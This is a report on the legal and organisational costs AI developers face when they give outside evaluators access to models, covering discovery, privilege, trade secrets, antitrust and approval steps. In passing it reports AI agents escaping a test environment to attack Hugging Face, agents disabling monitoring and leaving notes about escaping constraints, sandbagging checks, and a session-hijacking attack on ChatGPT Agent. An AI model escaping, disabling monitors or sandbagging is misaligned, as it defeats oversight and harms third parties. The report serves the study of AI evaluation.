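# Legal risk and the cost of giving outside researchers access to AI models

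## Who asks for access and why companies hesitate

Companies that build advanced AI models, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, test their own models and also let some outsiders test them or review how the company handles risk. These *external evaluators* come from small nonprofits, consulting firms, universities and government institutes, and they work with the developer's agreement. A few are *embedded evaluators*, who work inside the company using its equipment or internal systems. How much any of them may see and publish depends partly on the question they want to answer, but also on what might end up in court or leak to a rival, who inside the company has to approve, and how much staff time the work will take.

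In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI made the usual case that outside testers catch blind spots and stop a company from merely confirming what it already believes. Anthropic gave a further reason in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It wants to answer to the public for its decisions, but some of the relevant information would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. So it shows evaluators what it will not publish, and they report their evidence and conclusions. Evaluators are useful because they can see material too sensitive for everyone else, but that sensitivity also explains much of the companies' hesitation to give them access.

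Companies give outside evaluators access voluntarily. In September 2026 no law required outside evaluation, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, and the European Union's AI Act only recommends it to large developers. Developers therefore choose their evaluators and largely set the terms.

### The parties

Several groups at an AI developer have different concerns about a request for access. The company's own researchers may learn of a fault they had missed, but they also have to explain the model and help the outside researchers get their tests running. Lawyers look at what the company promises, what records the work creates and who could later obtain them. Security staff decide which machines and files the outside researchers may use.

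The best-known evaluator is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies what AI models can do on their own and whether that is dangerous. METR has said its top priority is the science of evaluation, meaning test methods that governments, companies' own teams and rival evaluators could also use. For this work, it wants formal arrangements and firm commitments on access. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, most wants earlier access to models. It objected in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders had often seen only the final version of a model, shortly before release.

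Evaluators also want time. NPR reported that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about dangerous biology, five business days to examine the company's Astra model before release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and then got four days. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

In *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from AI Evaluator Forum, more than 100 researchers and organization leaders asked that embedded work come with full editorial control, openness about the terms of the evaluation, and a ban on payment that depends on the findings. They also wanted evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the developer.

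That last condition is awkward for commercial evaluators. Anthropic's first embedded partner was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. The two companies said in Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that they each expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Accenture knows how businesses use AI, but another part of the firm promotes Anthropic's tools to those businesses, as NPR pointed out. Nonprofits also have ties to AI companies, though weaker ones. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of the companies' products give it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

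Academics mostly want results that they can compare across companies and publish. A Stanford project, HELM, runs the same set of tests on many developers' models, and Anthropic gave its developers access to run them on Claude. This took Anthropic little engineering work, but the company was unhappy with the result. According to Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023), the scores gave a misleading impression of Claude because HELM has to put its questions to every model in the same format, and Claude was trained on a different one. A company can reasonably worry about what outsiders publish even when no secret is at stake.

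Government testing bodies care most about national security. The main ones are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute, and both work with OpenAI under voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives a good example of how a company benefits. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and later tested the released version by attacking it. It found two security flaws that at first looked harmless. When combined with a trick that hijacks the AI, they let an attacker take over the session about half the time.

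### What a company can share

At a minimum, a company can give researchers the same access as its customers, through a chat product or an API, which lets other software send text to a model and receive its answers. This is enough for some purposes. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, observed in *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) that a researcher who suspects a system of unlawful discrimination may need only its inputs and outputs.

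An unreleased model is more useful to an evaluator, because the findings can still affect the decision to release it. But a model that is ready for customers refuses many dangerous requests, and evaluators learn little about the model's knowledge from a refusal. Developers therefore keep "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual refusals. OpenAI gave one to a panel of biology experts, who tried their own scenarios and scored how much the model would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves.

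Evaluators also ask for raw chains of thought, the unedited reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI let several organizations read these for GPT-5 to check for *sandbagging*, where a model does worse on purpose because it has noticed it is being tested. The final answers alone might not have been enough to detect it. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared raw chains of thought from their most capable internal models for a pilot exercise that METR described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

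Researchers may also ask for access to the model itself, through its training checkpoints or its weights. A training checkpoint is a copy that the developer saves partway through training, and a series of them can show when an unwanted behavior first appeared. The weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the company, so companies are less willing to share them than almost anything else. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, argued for at least partial access in a comment that NTIA quoted. It said that auditors need to be able to simulate what a thief would have in order to judge what the thief could do with stolen weights. A company can provide some of this access by letting evaluators fine-tune the model, that is, train it further on examples they choose, while keeping the weights on its own machines.

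A model's weights are of limited use to researchers who don't have large computers. When OpenAI prepared gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone may download, it trained versions of the model to be as dangerous as possible. OpenAI asked outsiders to review that experiment rather than repeat it, because few organizations beyond the big AI companies have the equipment and skill to do so.

The last kind of access is to internal documents and staff. OpenAI's embedded evaluators may receive source code, training data, technical documentation and material from its monitoring systems, and may talk with the engineers responsible, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This access matters because many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, including whether its monitoring covers every use and what happens after an alarm. Staff can also point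 out what evaluators have overlooked, as Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale argued in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Von Arx complained that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal chat. This category probably worries a company's lawyers most, because an internal message may prove what the company knew, which a model's answers seldom do.

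### From the 2023 pilots to evaluators inside the company

In 2023 outsiders got much less access. OpenAI gave ARC, whose evaluation team later became METR, early access to several versions of GPT-4. ARC could not fine-tune the model and never had access to the version OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. In the technical report published with the model, OpenAI acknowledged that ARC would have to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the risk.

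ARC also tested Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities, such as gathering resources, making copies of themselves and becoming hard to shut down. Anthropic expected a straightforward collaboration but ended up providing full-time scientific and engineering help. ARC withheld details of its method, as auditors usually do to protect the integrity of a test. After reading the final report, Anthropic's staff concluded that they could have helped ARC find more if they had known what it was trying.

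Anthropic called this work an audit. METR later rejected the word, saying "We should not be considered to have 'audited' GPT-4 or Claude," and described the tests as informal pilots or research collaborations. ARC had worked under confidentiality agreements, with neither a right nor a duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody had formally expected the results to influence a release, and the access was too limited for a proper evaluation. The two organizations agree on what happened but define "audit" differently. Anthropic used it for a deep, independent look at risks, whereas METR reserves it for work that provides meaningful oversight. METR's usage seems better for anyone judging an evaluation from outside, since even a clever test gives the public no assurance if nobody may report its results.

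Outside researchers' access changed quickly in 2026. Autonomous agents running on OpenAI's models went out of control and set off a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The problem arose long before there was a final version to test, so Apollo Research argued that the old kind of test could not have caught it. By late November, METR staff were working inside Anthropic, and OpenAI had signed agreements with four embedded evaluators.

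### Two legal problems

Companies and outside researchers face different legal risks. When a company gives researchers access, they may take its secrets or leave records that an opponent can use in court. Researchers who test a model through public access, without an agreement, may face legal claims themselves. In 2024, NTIA listed the two kinds of risk separately. For researchers, it named claims for infringing copyright, breaking a contract or getting around a site's terms of service. For companies, it named the exposure of trade secrets and of the controls that prevent misuse. A negotiated contract can reduce the company's risk but doesn't protect researchers who work without one, so several commenters asked NTIA for a safe harbor, a protection from liability for research into AI risks.

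Even an invited tester may get a model to produce information that the law restricts, such as information on weapons, and Anthropic warned in 2023 that this could have legal consequences.

Among companies' reasons for hesitating, the fear of leaks has the best public evidence. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported in October 2026, citing two unnamed people, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish and worried that evaluators would take proprietary information to rivals. Anthropic replied that this was not an accurate account of all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. A third person said that evaluators sometimes need the same information to judge the risk that a company regards as crucial intellectual property.

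Much of that intellectual property consists of *trade secrets*. The US patent office's *Intellectual Property Toolkit* defines a trade secret as information that has economic value because others do not know it, and that its owner has made reasonable efforts to keep secret. LegalZoom's *What Is a Trade Secret?* gives the example of the lubricant WD-40, whose makers keep its formula in a bank vault. The vault protects the formula and also helps show that the company has made reasonable efforts to keep it secret. A company that let visitors read about its training methods without a promise of secrecy would weaken its claim that the methods are secret.

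The promise is usually a *confidentiality agreement*, or non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract to use information only for a stated purpose and not to pass it on. Someone who has designed a product and wants a manufacturer's quote can have the manufacturer sign one first, as a Northern Irish business advice site explains in *Non-disclosure agreements*. British universities have to answer freedom-of-information requests, so the government's guidance, *Non-disclosure agreements* (2015), tells companies to make an exception for such requests in any NDA with a university.

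A court can also order disclosure despite an NDA. Contract terms that OpenAI has published allow the recipient to disclose what a law or court order requires, provided that it tries to limit the disclosure and lets the other party take part in the proceeding. The usual route is *discovery*, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand relevant documents from the other. Khoury's *What Is Discovery in a Lawsuit?* gives the example of a fired employee who sues and can probably obtain their personnel file this way. A party can also subpoena records from people outside the dispute, as California Courts' *Discovery in civil cases* explains, so an evaluator may have to hand over notes and copies. This is a realistic possibility for OpenAI, which California sued in the same week of November 2026 that the company announced its embedded evaluators.

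Some documents stay out of discovery because of *privilege*, a legal right to keep certain communications, chiefly those with lawyers, out of court. Privilege is easy to lose. LegalZoom's *What Is Attorney-Client Privilege?* gives the example of bringing a friend to a meeting with your lawyer, in which case privilege does not cover what you say there. Showing a third party what you told your lawyer in confidence will probably also lose the privilege, which is called *waiver*. Evaluators are third parties, and Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that even METR's staff at Anthropic, who see roughly what the company's own risk assessors see, get no legally privileged information. If lawyers have run a company's inquiry into an accident, that exclusion could cover much of what an evaluator wants to read.

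## Finding the company's legal risks

When outside researchers request access, a company's lawyer mostly asks what an opponent in court or a rival could do with the results. Some of these risks are near certain after a serious incident and others are remote, and much of the lawyer's skill lies in telling them apart. The relevant law is mainly American, because the largest developers and most of the people suing them are in the United States.

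### Findings that prove the company knew

When an evaluator reports a flaw, the company gains a dated record that it knew about the danger. This does little legal harm unless somebody gets hurt. A person who sues for negligence has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, and a company that read about the flaw but did nothing will struggle to explain why. In California, the company may also have to pay punitive damages on top of compensation if the plaintiff proves by clear and convincing evidence that it consciously disregarded other people's safety. A report that nobody acted on would be strong evidence of this.

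Plaintiffs already use AI companies' own safety work as evidence against them. Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a complaint written for the San Francisco court, cites a flag from OpenAI's automated safety system as proof that the company knew. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) uses rushed safety testing against the company. Its claims include "negligent undertaking", the idea that someone who takes on a protective task has to do it carefully. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, Florida's attorney general accused OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of ignoring "internal and external safety warnings", a category that includes evaluators' reports.

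A company's legal opponents can argue that it was on notice of a risk even without an outside evaluator's findings. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, a group of state attorneys general wrote to the company that it had been "on notice of the risks" (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). Their evidence included notes an agent had left about escaping OpenAI's internal constraints, and earlier tests in which monitoring systems had been disconnected. They also quoted unnamed people familiar with the company's training practices.

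This risk is high for any developer that has a serious incident, and an outside report adds to records that the company would have anyway. But the report is stronger evidence than most of those records. A company can dismiss a worried chat message as one engineer's opinion, but it is harder to dismiss findings it formally received from an evaluator it chose. Courts usually exclude evidence of repairs made after an injury when a plaintiff offers it to prove negligence, so that companies aren't afraid to make repairs. That rule doesn't cover a report written before the injury.

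### California's suit against OpenAI

The Hugging Face attack led to the most important lawsuit so far for companies considering outside testing. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. Agents running on experimental models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the state counts about 700 attacking agents and 17,600 hostile actions. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later.

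IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains the state's two claims. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state argues that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tests its models and let its agents enter other people's systems without permission. The second is public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

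Bonta wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, repayment of money the company improperly obtained, and any profits from the conduct. The total penalty could be large, because a misleading statement can reach many people and a court may count many violations. Bonta also wants court orders that would change OpenAI's practices. For a company whose business depends on training the next model quickly, those orders could easily cost more than the penalties.

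Much of the evidence in California's case against OpenAI comes from the company itself. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on OpenAI's admission to investigators that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The Attorney General also cites OpenAI's report that agents inside the company had been able to switch off monitoring, and its later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

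The state also calls OpenAI's earlier reassurances misleading. The company had said that it tested models in secure environments with robust monitoring. The state further says that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. According to Headwaters Wire, one of these is the Preparedness Framework, the company's published plan for handling dangerous abilities, which calls for continuous monitoring.

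Outside research may well have led California to some incidents, but the most damaging number, 80, came from OpenAI's own answers to investigators. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis of the attack on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's own report. California names neither group in the introduction to its complaint, where it says only that "OpenAI and third parties" have identified similar attacks. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* reports that the suit mentions incidents found by outside researchers, but that 80 is more than those researchers had discovered.

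OpenAI has cited independent work in its defense. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, answered the suit by pointing to "detailed technical and independent reports" and said that the state was singling out OpenAI for a problem that every major lab had identified. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) adds that OpenAI described one report as separate, independent and commissioned by the company. OpenAI had already referred to the work by METR and Redwood in its August 31 reply to US Representative Greg Casar, who had asked about the incidents. Casar called the reply insufficient and complained that OpenAI had not released the logs. An independent report can show good faith, but it doesn't replace the underlying records for someone who has asked for them.

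The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI has cooperated with the state's investigation. On September 30, Bonta's office served the company with an investigative subpoena, a formal demand for information that doesn't require a lawsuit. The state says OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*).

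If OpenAI had published nothing, the state would have had less to quote. But the state treats the missing information as part of the wrongdoing, and the gap between 27 incidents and more than 80 helps it make that case. A cautious lawyer who cut disclosures to give the state less to quote would therefore strengthen its case about missing information.

Alabama opened its own investigation of OpenAI in August, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Myrow says that 15 other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its Hugging Face records. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, is investigating the whole industry. Bonta told TheWrap in September that his office was also examining Anthropic.

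At least eight states had already sued OpenAI over harm they blame on ChatGPT. Florida sued first, in June, bringing ten counts and seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Four days before California filed, nonprofits sued five developers together. Their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), uses news reports of incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic against all five, so one company's disclosure can become evidence in a case against its rivals.

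### Discovery and subpoenas

Anyone who sues over a model's safety will almost certainly demand its test records. Discovery covers drafts, notes and emails with the evaluator as well as the final report, if they are relevant. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery in the California case could produce a fuller account of what happened. Much of it may stay private if the parties settle before trial.

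Many plaintiffs can also use the same documents against a company. San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) groups at least five suits from Los Angeles and San Francisco in one coordinated proceeding. One judge can manage discovery for all of them, so every plaintiff may get an important test report after OpenAI produces it once.

Companies have asked courts to recognize a privilege for frank self-criticism, with little success. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court refused to shield a ship operator's routine safety reviews, reasoning that companies have good reasons to hold such reviews whether or not an opponent can read them later. California's Court of Appeal also refused to create such a privilege in *Cloud v. Superior Court* (1996). Judges will usually issue a protective order instead, which limits who may see sensitive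 documents and what they may do with them. The order protects the company's secrets from rivals much better than it protects the company from the plaintiff.

During its lawsuit with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode and The Midas Project, two nonprofits that had criticized its restructuring. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that OpenAI wanted their communications with lawmakers and former OpenAI employees. Encode's lawyer called this intimidation. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company was looking for conflicts of interest and ties to competitors. An evaluator who keeps test logs from an unreleased model would be a more obvious target than either group.

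People may also come forward on their own. Bonta's office has invited anyone with relevant information to contact it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. A confidentiality agreement does little to prevent this, because federal trade secret law gives immunity to a person who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official to report a suspected violation of law.

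A company that expects a lawsuit has to keep the relevant records, and a judge can penalize it for deleting them. This affects evaluators because a routine promise to delete everything after 30 days may conflict with a demand to preserve records, like the one from the 15 states.

### Privilege and waiver

A company loses little by showing an evaluator facts. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that attorney-client privilege protects communications with lawyers but not the facts in them. An engineer has to answer truthfully about whether monitoring was switched off, even if the engineer has also told the company's lawyer. Showing an evaluator the lawyer's memo is riskier, because an opponent may then demand that memo and related ones.

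A confidentiality agreement may not keep a company from losing privilege over documents it shares. In *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012), a federal appeals court held that a party that had shared privileged documents with the government could not withhold them from others, even though it had such an agreement. Most federal appeals courts that have considered this "selective waiver" have rejected it. A statute can change the result for documents shared with particular public bodies, but a private evaluator can't count on that.

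A different protection, which is harder to lose, covers *work product*, meaning material that a company or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit. A company usually loses this protection only by showing the material to an opponent or making it much more likely that an opponent will get it. Sharing the material with an evaluator who is bound to secrecy might therefore be safe, but it looks much less safe if the evaluator also has a right to publish.

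Courts let a company's lawyers hire an evaluator and keep the findings confidential when the lawyers need the evaluator's expertise to give legal advice. In *United States v. Kovel* (1961), an appeals court compared an accountant to an interpreter, without whom the lawyer couldn't understand the client. But hiring the evaluator through a lawyer is not enough on its own. After a data breach at Capital One, the bank's lawyers took charge of an investigation by Mandiant, a security firm that already worked for the bank. In 2020, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over Mandiant's report because the bank would have commissioned much the same report without any lawsuit. The bank had also shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant.

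Most evaluations of AI models are ordinary safety work in this sense. Even if privilege did apply, the company would have to give it up to publish the findings, and publication is much of the purpose of an outside evaluation. The retailer Target handled a similar problem by running two investigations of its data breach, one for its lawyers and one for ordinary business purposes. In 2015 a federal court protected most of the lawyers' material. An AI company can do the same if it keeps the two investigations separate, with an evaluator who works from logs and interviews and never sees the legal analysis.

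Waiver is therefore very likely when a company shares privileged material, but a company can avoid it by withholding the material, as Anthropic does with METR. Evaluators face a harder problem when a company routes ordinary engineering discussions through its lawyers and then calls them privileged. Copying a lawyer on an email doesn't make the email privileged, but an evaluator has no judge to rule on the company's claim.

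### Public safety claims that a report contradicts

Under the Unfair Competition Law and the federal ban on deceptive practices, which the FTC enforces, a company can be liable for a public statement that is likely to mislead. Leading AI companies have said a great deal about safety, so an outside report has more to contradict than if they had said little. The company may have made the statement years before the test. It may also make one afterwards, for example by calling a model safe after reading a report that found otherwise, and this is harder to defend.

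A statement about the testing can also mislead. Most readers who see "Independent experts tested this model" will assume that the experts had enough time and tested the model now on sale. Given how short some of these tests have been, a careful lawyer would insist on stating the dates and the version.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, which makes those frameworks riskier to ignore. In February 2026 a watchdog group said OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that the company had rated as a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. An outside evaluator who compares a company's practice with its framework may produce the evidence needed in such a dispute.

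Investors can sue too. Federal securities law forbids materially misleading statements in connection with the sale of securities, whether the company is private or listed. A company's legal risk grows when it sells shares to the public, because buyers can then sue over errors in the offering documents without proving that the company meant to mislead. In August, Insurance Journal described OpenAI as heading for an initial public offering.

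What a company tells investors after finding a problem can cause it more trouble than the discovery itself, as happened to Google's parent company, Alphabet. In 2018 Google found and fixed a flaw in its social network Google+ that had exposed users' private data. An internal memo warned that disclosure would attract regulators, and Alphabet then told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. In 2021 a federal appeals court let the investors' main claims go ahead, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

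This is one of the more likely risks on the list for a developer with a published framework and many public promises. The company can reduce it before any evaluator arrives by checking whether its existing claims are still true.

### Secrets, customer data and exports

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act and similar state laws let a company sue someone who uses or discloses its trade secrets without permission. A signed confidentiality agreement helps the company show that it protected those secrets, but an evaluator may still publish a secret. The company can then claim damages but can't make the information secret again.

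People's memories are harder to control than files. An evaluator may work for several developers in a year and then take a job with one of them. California law voids most agreements that stop a worker from joining a competitor, so a company there has to rely on the evaluator's duty to keep its secrets. A serious leak by a known evaluator under a good contract is probably unlikely, because no developer would give access to an evaluator with a reputation for leaking, but the loss could still be very large.

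Customer data creates legal risk when evaluators read real conversations, for example when checking a company's monitoring. European data protection law requires a legal basis for showing personal data to another organization. US federal law restricts when a communications provider may voluntarily disclose the content of its users' messages, although how it applies to chatbots is less settled than how it applies to email. Contracts with business customers often go further and limit who may handle their data, so a company can breach its contract with a bank or a hospital without breaking any privacy statute. The company avoids these risks if evaluators use only their own prompts. In other cases, it can reduce them by removing names or supplying artificial examples.

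Courts can order a company to disclose user conversations even after names have been removed. In January 2026, a federal judge upheld an order requiring OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations in the copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and other publishers. If a company copies conversations for an evaluator, someone could demand that copy too.

Export controls are easy to overlook because they can apply even when nothing leaves the country. Under the US Export Administration Regulations, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national can count as an export to that person's country. Permanent residents are exempt. The risk depends on the evaluator's nationality and on whether the regulations control the item. Asking a model ordinary questions over the internet doesn't transfer its weights or code, so the risk is low for most tests.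 It rises when evaluators receive weights, code or detailed answers about weapons.

In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licenses to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. Four months later, it announced that it would rescind the rule. Counsel has to check which export rules are in force when the company shares weights, because the company can face civil penalties even if it breaks them by mistake.

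### When rivals share information

Antitrust law matters when an evaluation connects competing companies. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and exchanging sensitive business information can be evidence of such an agreement or can itself break the law. An evaluator who works with several developers could unintentionally pass such information between them. METR's pilot in early 2026, for example, used confidential material from four rivals. That isn't suspicious by itself, but it would be a problem if one company learned through METR when another planned to release a model or what it would charge.

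Sharing technical findings carries much less antitrust risk. In 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of information about cybersecurity threats was unlikely to raise concerns, since such information is usually technical and differs from plans about prices or output. The same reasoning fits a warning that a certain prompt defeats a model's safeguards. But the 2014 statement was about cyber threats, and in December 2024 the agencies withdrew their broader guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which left counsel with less official guidance.

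Agreements between developers about what to do next carry more legal risk. Two developers who read the same alarming report can lawfully delay their next models if each decides independently. But if they promise each other to delay, they have agreed to keep products off the market, and a safety motive may not be a valid defense. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defense in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), where engineers had banned competitive bidding on the ground that it would lead to unsafe buildings.

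Encouragement from government officials doesn't give companies immunity from antitrust law. The Supreme Court ruled this in a 1940 case about oil companies, and the ruling might matter to AI developers that have signed a nonbinding agreement on responsible development organized by the White House. An antitrust claim based only on shared safety findings seems unlikely, but private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses, so lawyers tend to be more cautious than the probability alone would suggest.

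### Is it safer not to know?

After seeing such a list, a company might decide that not testing is safer, since no opponent can demand a report that doesn't exist. The following example, which uses invented numbers, shows when that would be right.

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a dangerous flaw. If it does, the flaw causes harm 20% of the time, and a court holds the company liable for $500 million in 30% of those cases. Without a test, the expected cost is 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.30 × $500 million, or $3 million.

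Now the company invites an evaluator, whose test has a 70% chance of finding the flaw if it is there. Having documented knowledge of the flaw doubles the company's chance of liability to 60%. Flaws that the test misses still cost $0.9 million on average. The rest of the cost depends on what the company does about the flaws it knows of.

| What the company does | Cost from missed flaws | Cost from found flaws | Total expected cost |
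|---|---|---|---|
| Tests, and its fix cuts the chance of harm to 2% | $0.90 million | $0.42 million | $1.32 million |
| Tests, and its fix cuts the chance of harm to 10% | $0.90 million | $2.10 million | $3.00 million |
| Tests and fixes nothing | $0.90 million | $4.20 million | $5.10 million |

The company breaks even if fixing a flaw that the test finds halves the chance of harm, from 20% to 10%, because knowing about the flaw doubles the chance of liability, from 30% to 60%. Both 20% × 30% and 10% × 60% equal 6%, so the break-even point doesn't depend on the size of the damages or how often the test works. If knowledge tripled the chance of liability, the fix would have to cut the chance of harm to a third of its original level.

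Not knowing is therefore safer for a company that will ignore what it learns. With the better fix, though, a company comes out ahead by testing if it repairs more than about 56% of the flaws that the test finds. Punitive damages would widen the gap. If knowledge also doubled the award to $1 billion, testing would cost $1.74 million with the better fix and $9.3 million with no fix.

The example leaves out the price of the test and the fix, as well as the harm to people. At the company's break-even point, the overall chance of harm has still fallen from 2% to 1.3%, so a company that considers only its own liability will test less than the public would want.

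The weakest assumption is that a company that never looked has only a 30% chance of liability, because failing to test can itself be negligent. The classic American case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tugs carried such radios, but the court still held the owners responsible, since a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. California's Supreme Court similarly held in 1991 that a manufacturer can be liable for failing to warn of a danger that was "knowable" from the best scientific knowledge available.

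In the example, if not testing raised the chance of liability from 30% to 40%, it would cost $4 million. A fix would then only have to cut the chance of harm to just under 15%.

Directors have their own reason to look for legal risks, because shareholders may be able to sue them for failing to monitor risks central to the business. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, whose contaminated ice cream had killed three people, over allegations that the board had no system for keeping itself informed about food safety. OpenAI's foundation and its main company are both Delaware corporations, and OpenAI's board would have trouble arguing that model safety is less central to its business than food safety was to Blue Bell's.

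A company that starts a test and then stops it may be in the worst position. School districts suing Meta alleged in 2025 that it had ended an internal study after early results suggested that people felt less depressed and anxious after a week off Facebook. Meta said it had stopped because the study was flawed. Whatever the reason, the plaintiffs can now cite both the early results and the decision to stop.

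But the duty to test has limits. In *Valentine v. Baxter Healthcare* (1999), California's Court of Appeal refused to recognize a separate duty to run long-term tests on breast implants when nobody could say what those tests would have shown. An AI developer could make the same argument, but it would be weaker if an outside researcher had since run the missing test in an afternoon.

Courts have decided few of these questions for AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over the chatbot Character.AI go forward, but the parties agreed to settle before trial. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a plaintiff who had sued Meta and other social media companies over addictive design, which shows that a jury can hold software companies responsible for design choices. IBTimes UK points out that no court has ruled on whether OpenAI broke California law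 or created a public nuisance. Courts also haven't settled how much outside testing a careful AI developer has to allow, or how much credit the developer earns for acting on the results.

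## Counting the cost of review, approval and support

Someone at the company has to assess these legal risks for each new request, and other groups besides the lawyers have to approve it. AI developers rarely publish their approval procedures, so the process described below is one typical of a large software company. At a smaller company, the same person may do several of these jobs.

| Step | Who can stop the request | What usually delays it |
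|---|---|---|
| Finding a sponsor | The team that would host the work | Nobody has time, or the sponsor changes jobs |
| Legal review | Company lawyers | A vague test plan or a pending lawsuit |
| Security review | Security staff | Questions about the evaluator's machines and people |
| Privacy review | Privacy lawyers, if the work involves user data | Removing names and checking customer contracts |
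| Communications review | The executive in charge of the release | Disagreement over who may announce what, and when |
| Contract | Whoever signs for either side | Ownership, publication and liability |
| Accounts and engineering | The team that runs the model | Too little computing power, or a model that keeps crashing |
| Support during the work | The sponsor's manager | Bugs, staff turnover and a moving release date |

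The sponsor probably matters most. This is an employee, often on a safety or policy team, who wants the results and will keep asking colleagues about the paperwork. Without a sponsor, a request can go unanswered until the researcher gives up. Personal contacts therefore help. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) cites earlier research that found a "strong impression" among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees made it easier to get into the company's programs. Even for subsidized use of a released model, Anthropic took about four weeks to review an application and OpenAI took four to six.

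Lawyers and security staff usually only advise, and an executive decides. But an executive who overrules them takes the blame if something leaks, so the executive usually accepts their objections. The reviews also depend on one another. If the security team insists that evaluators use company laptops, the lawyers have to rewrite the clause on equipment, and someone has to check that the evaluators' software will run on those laptops.

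Researchers can avoid a round of questions by describing the test in full at the start. When the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, wanted to test models before release, developers asked how it would run the tests, how long they would take and how it would report back. Some companies also investigate the testers. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit's graded survey of AI companies, Google DeepMind said it checks each outside tester's governance and commercial ties.

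### Contracts with universities

A professor usually can't sign a research contract for the university. The university's contracts office does that, and it has its own rules about which terms it can accept.

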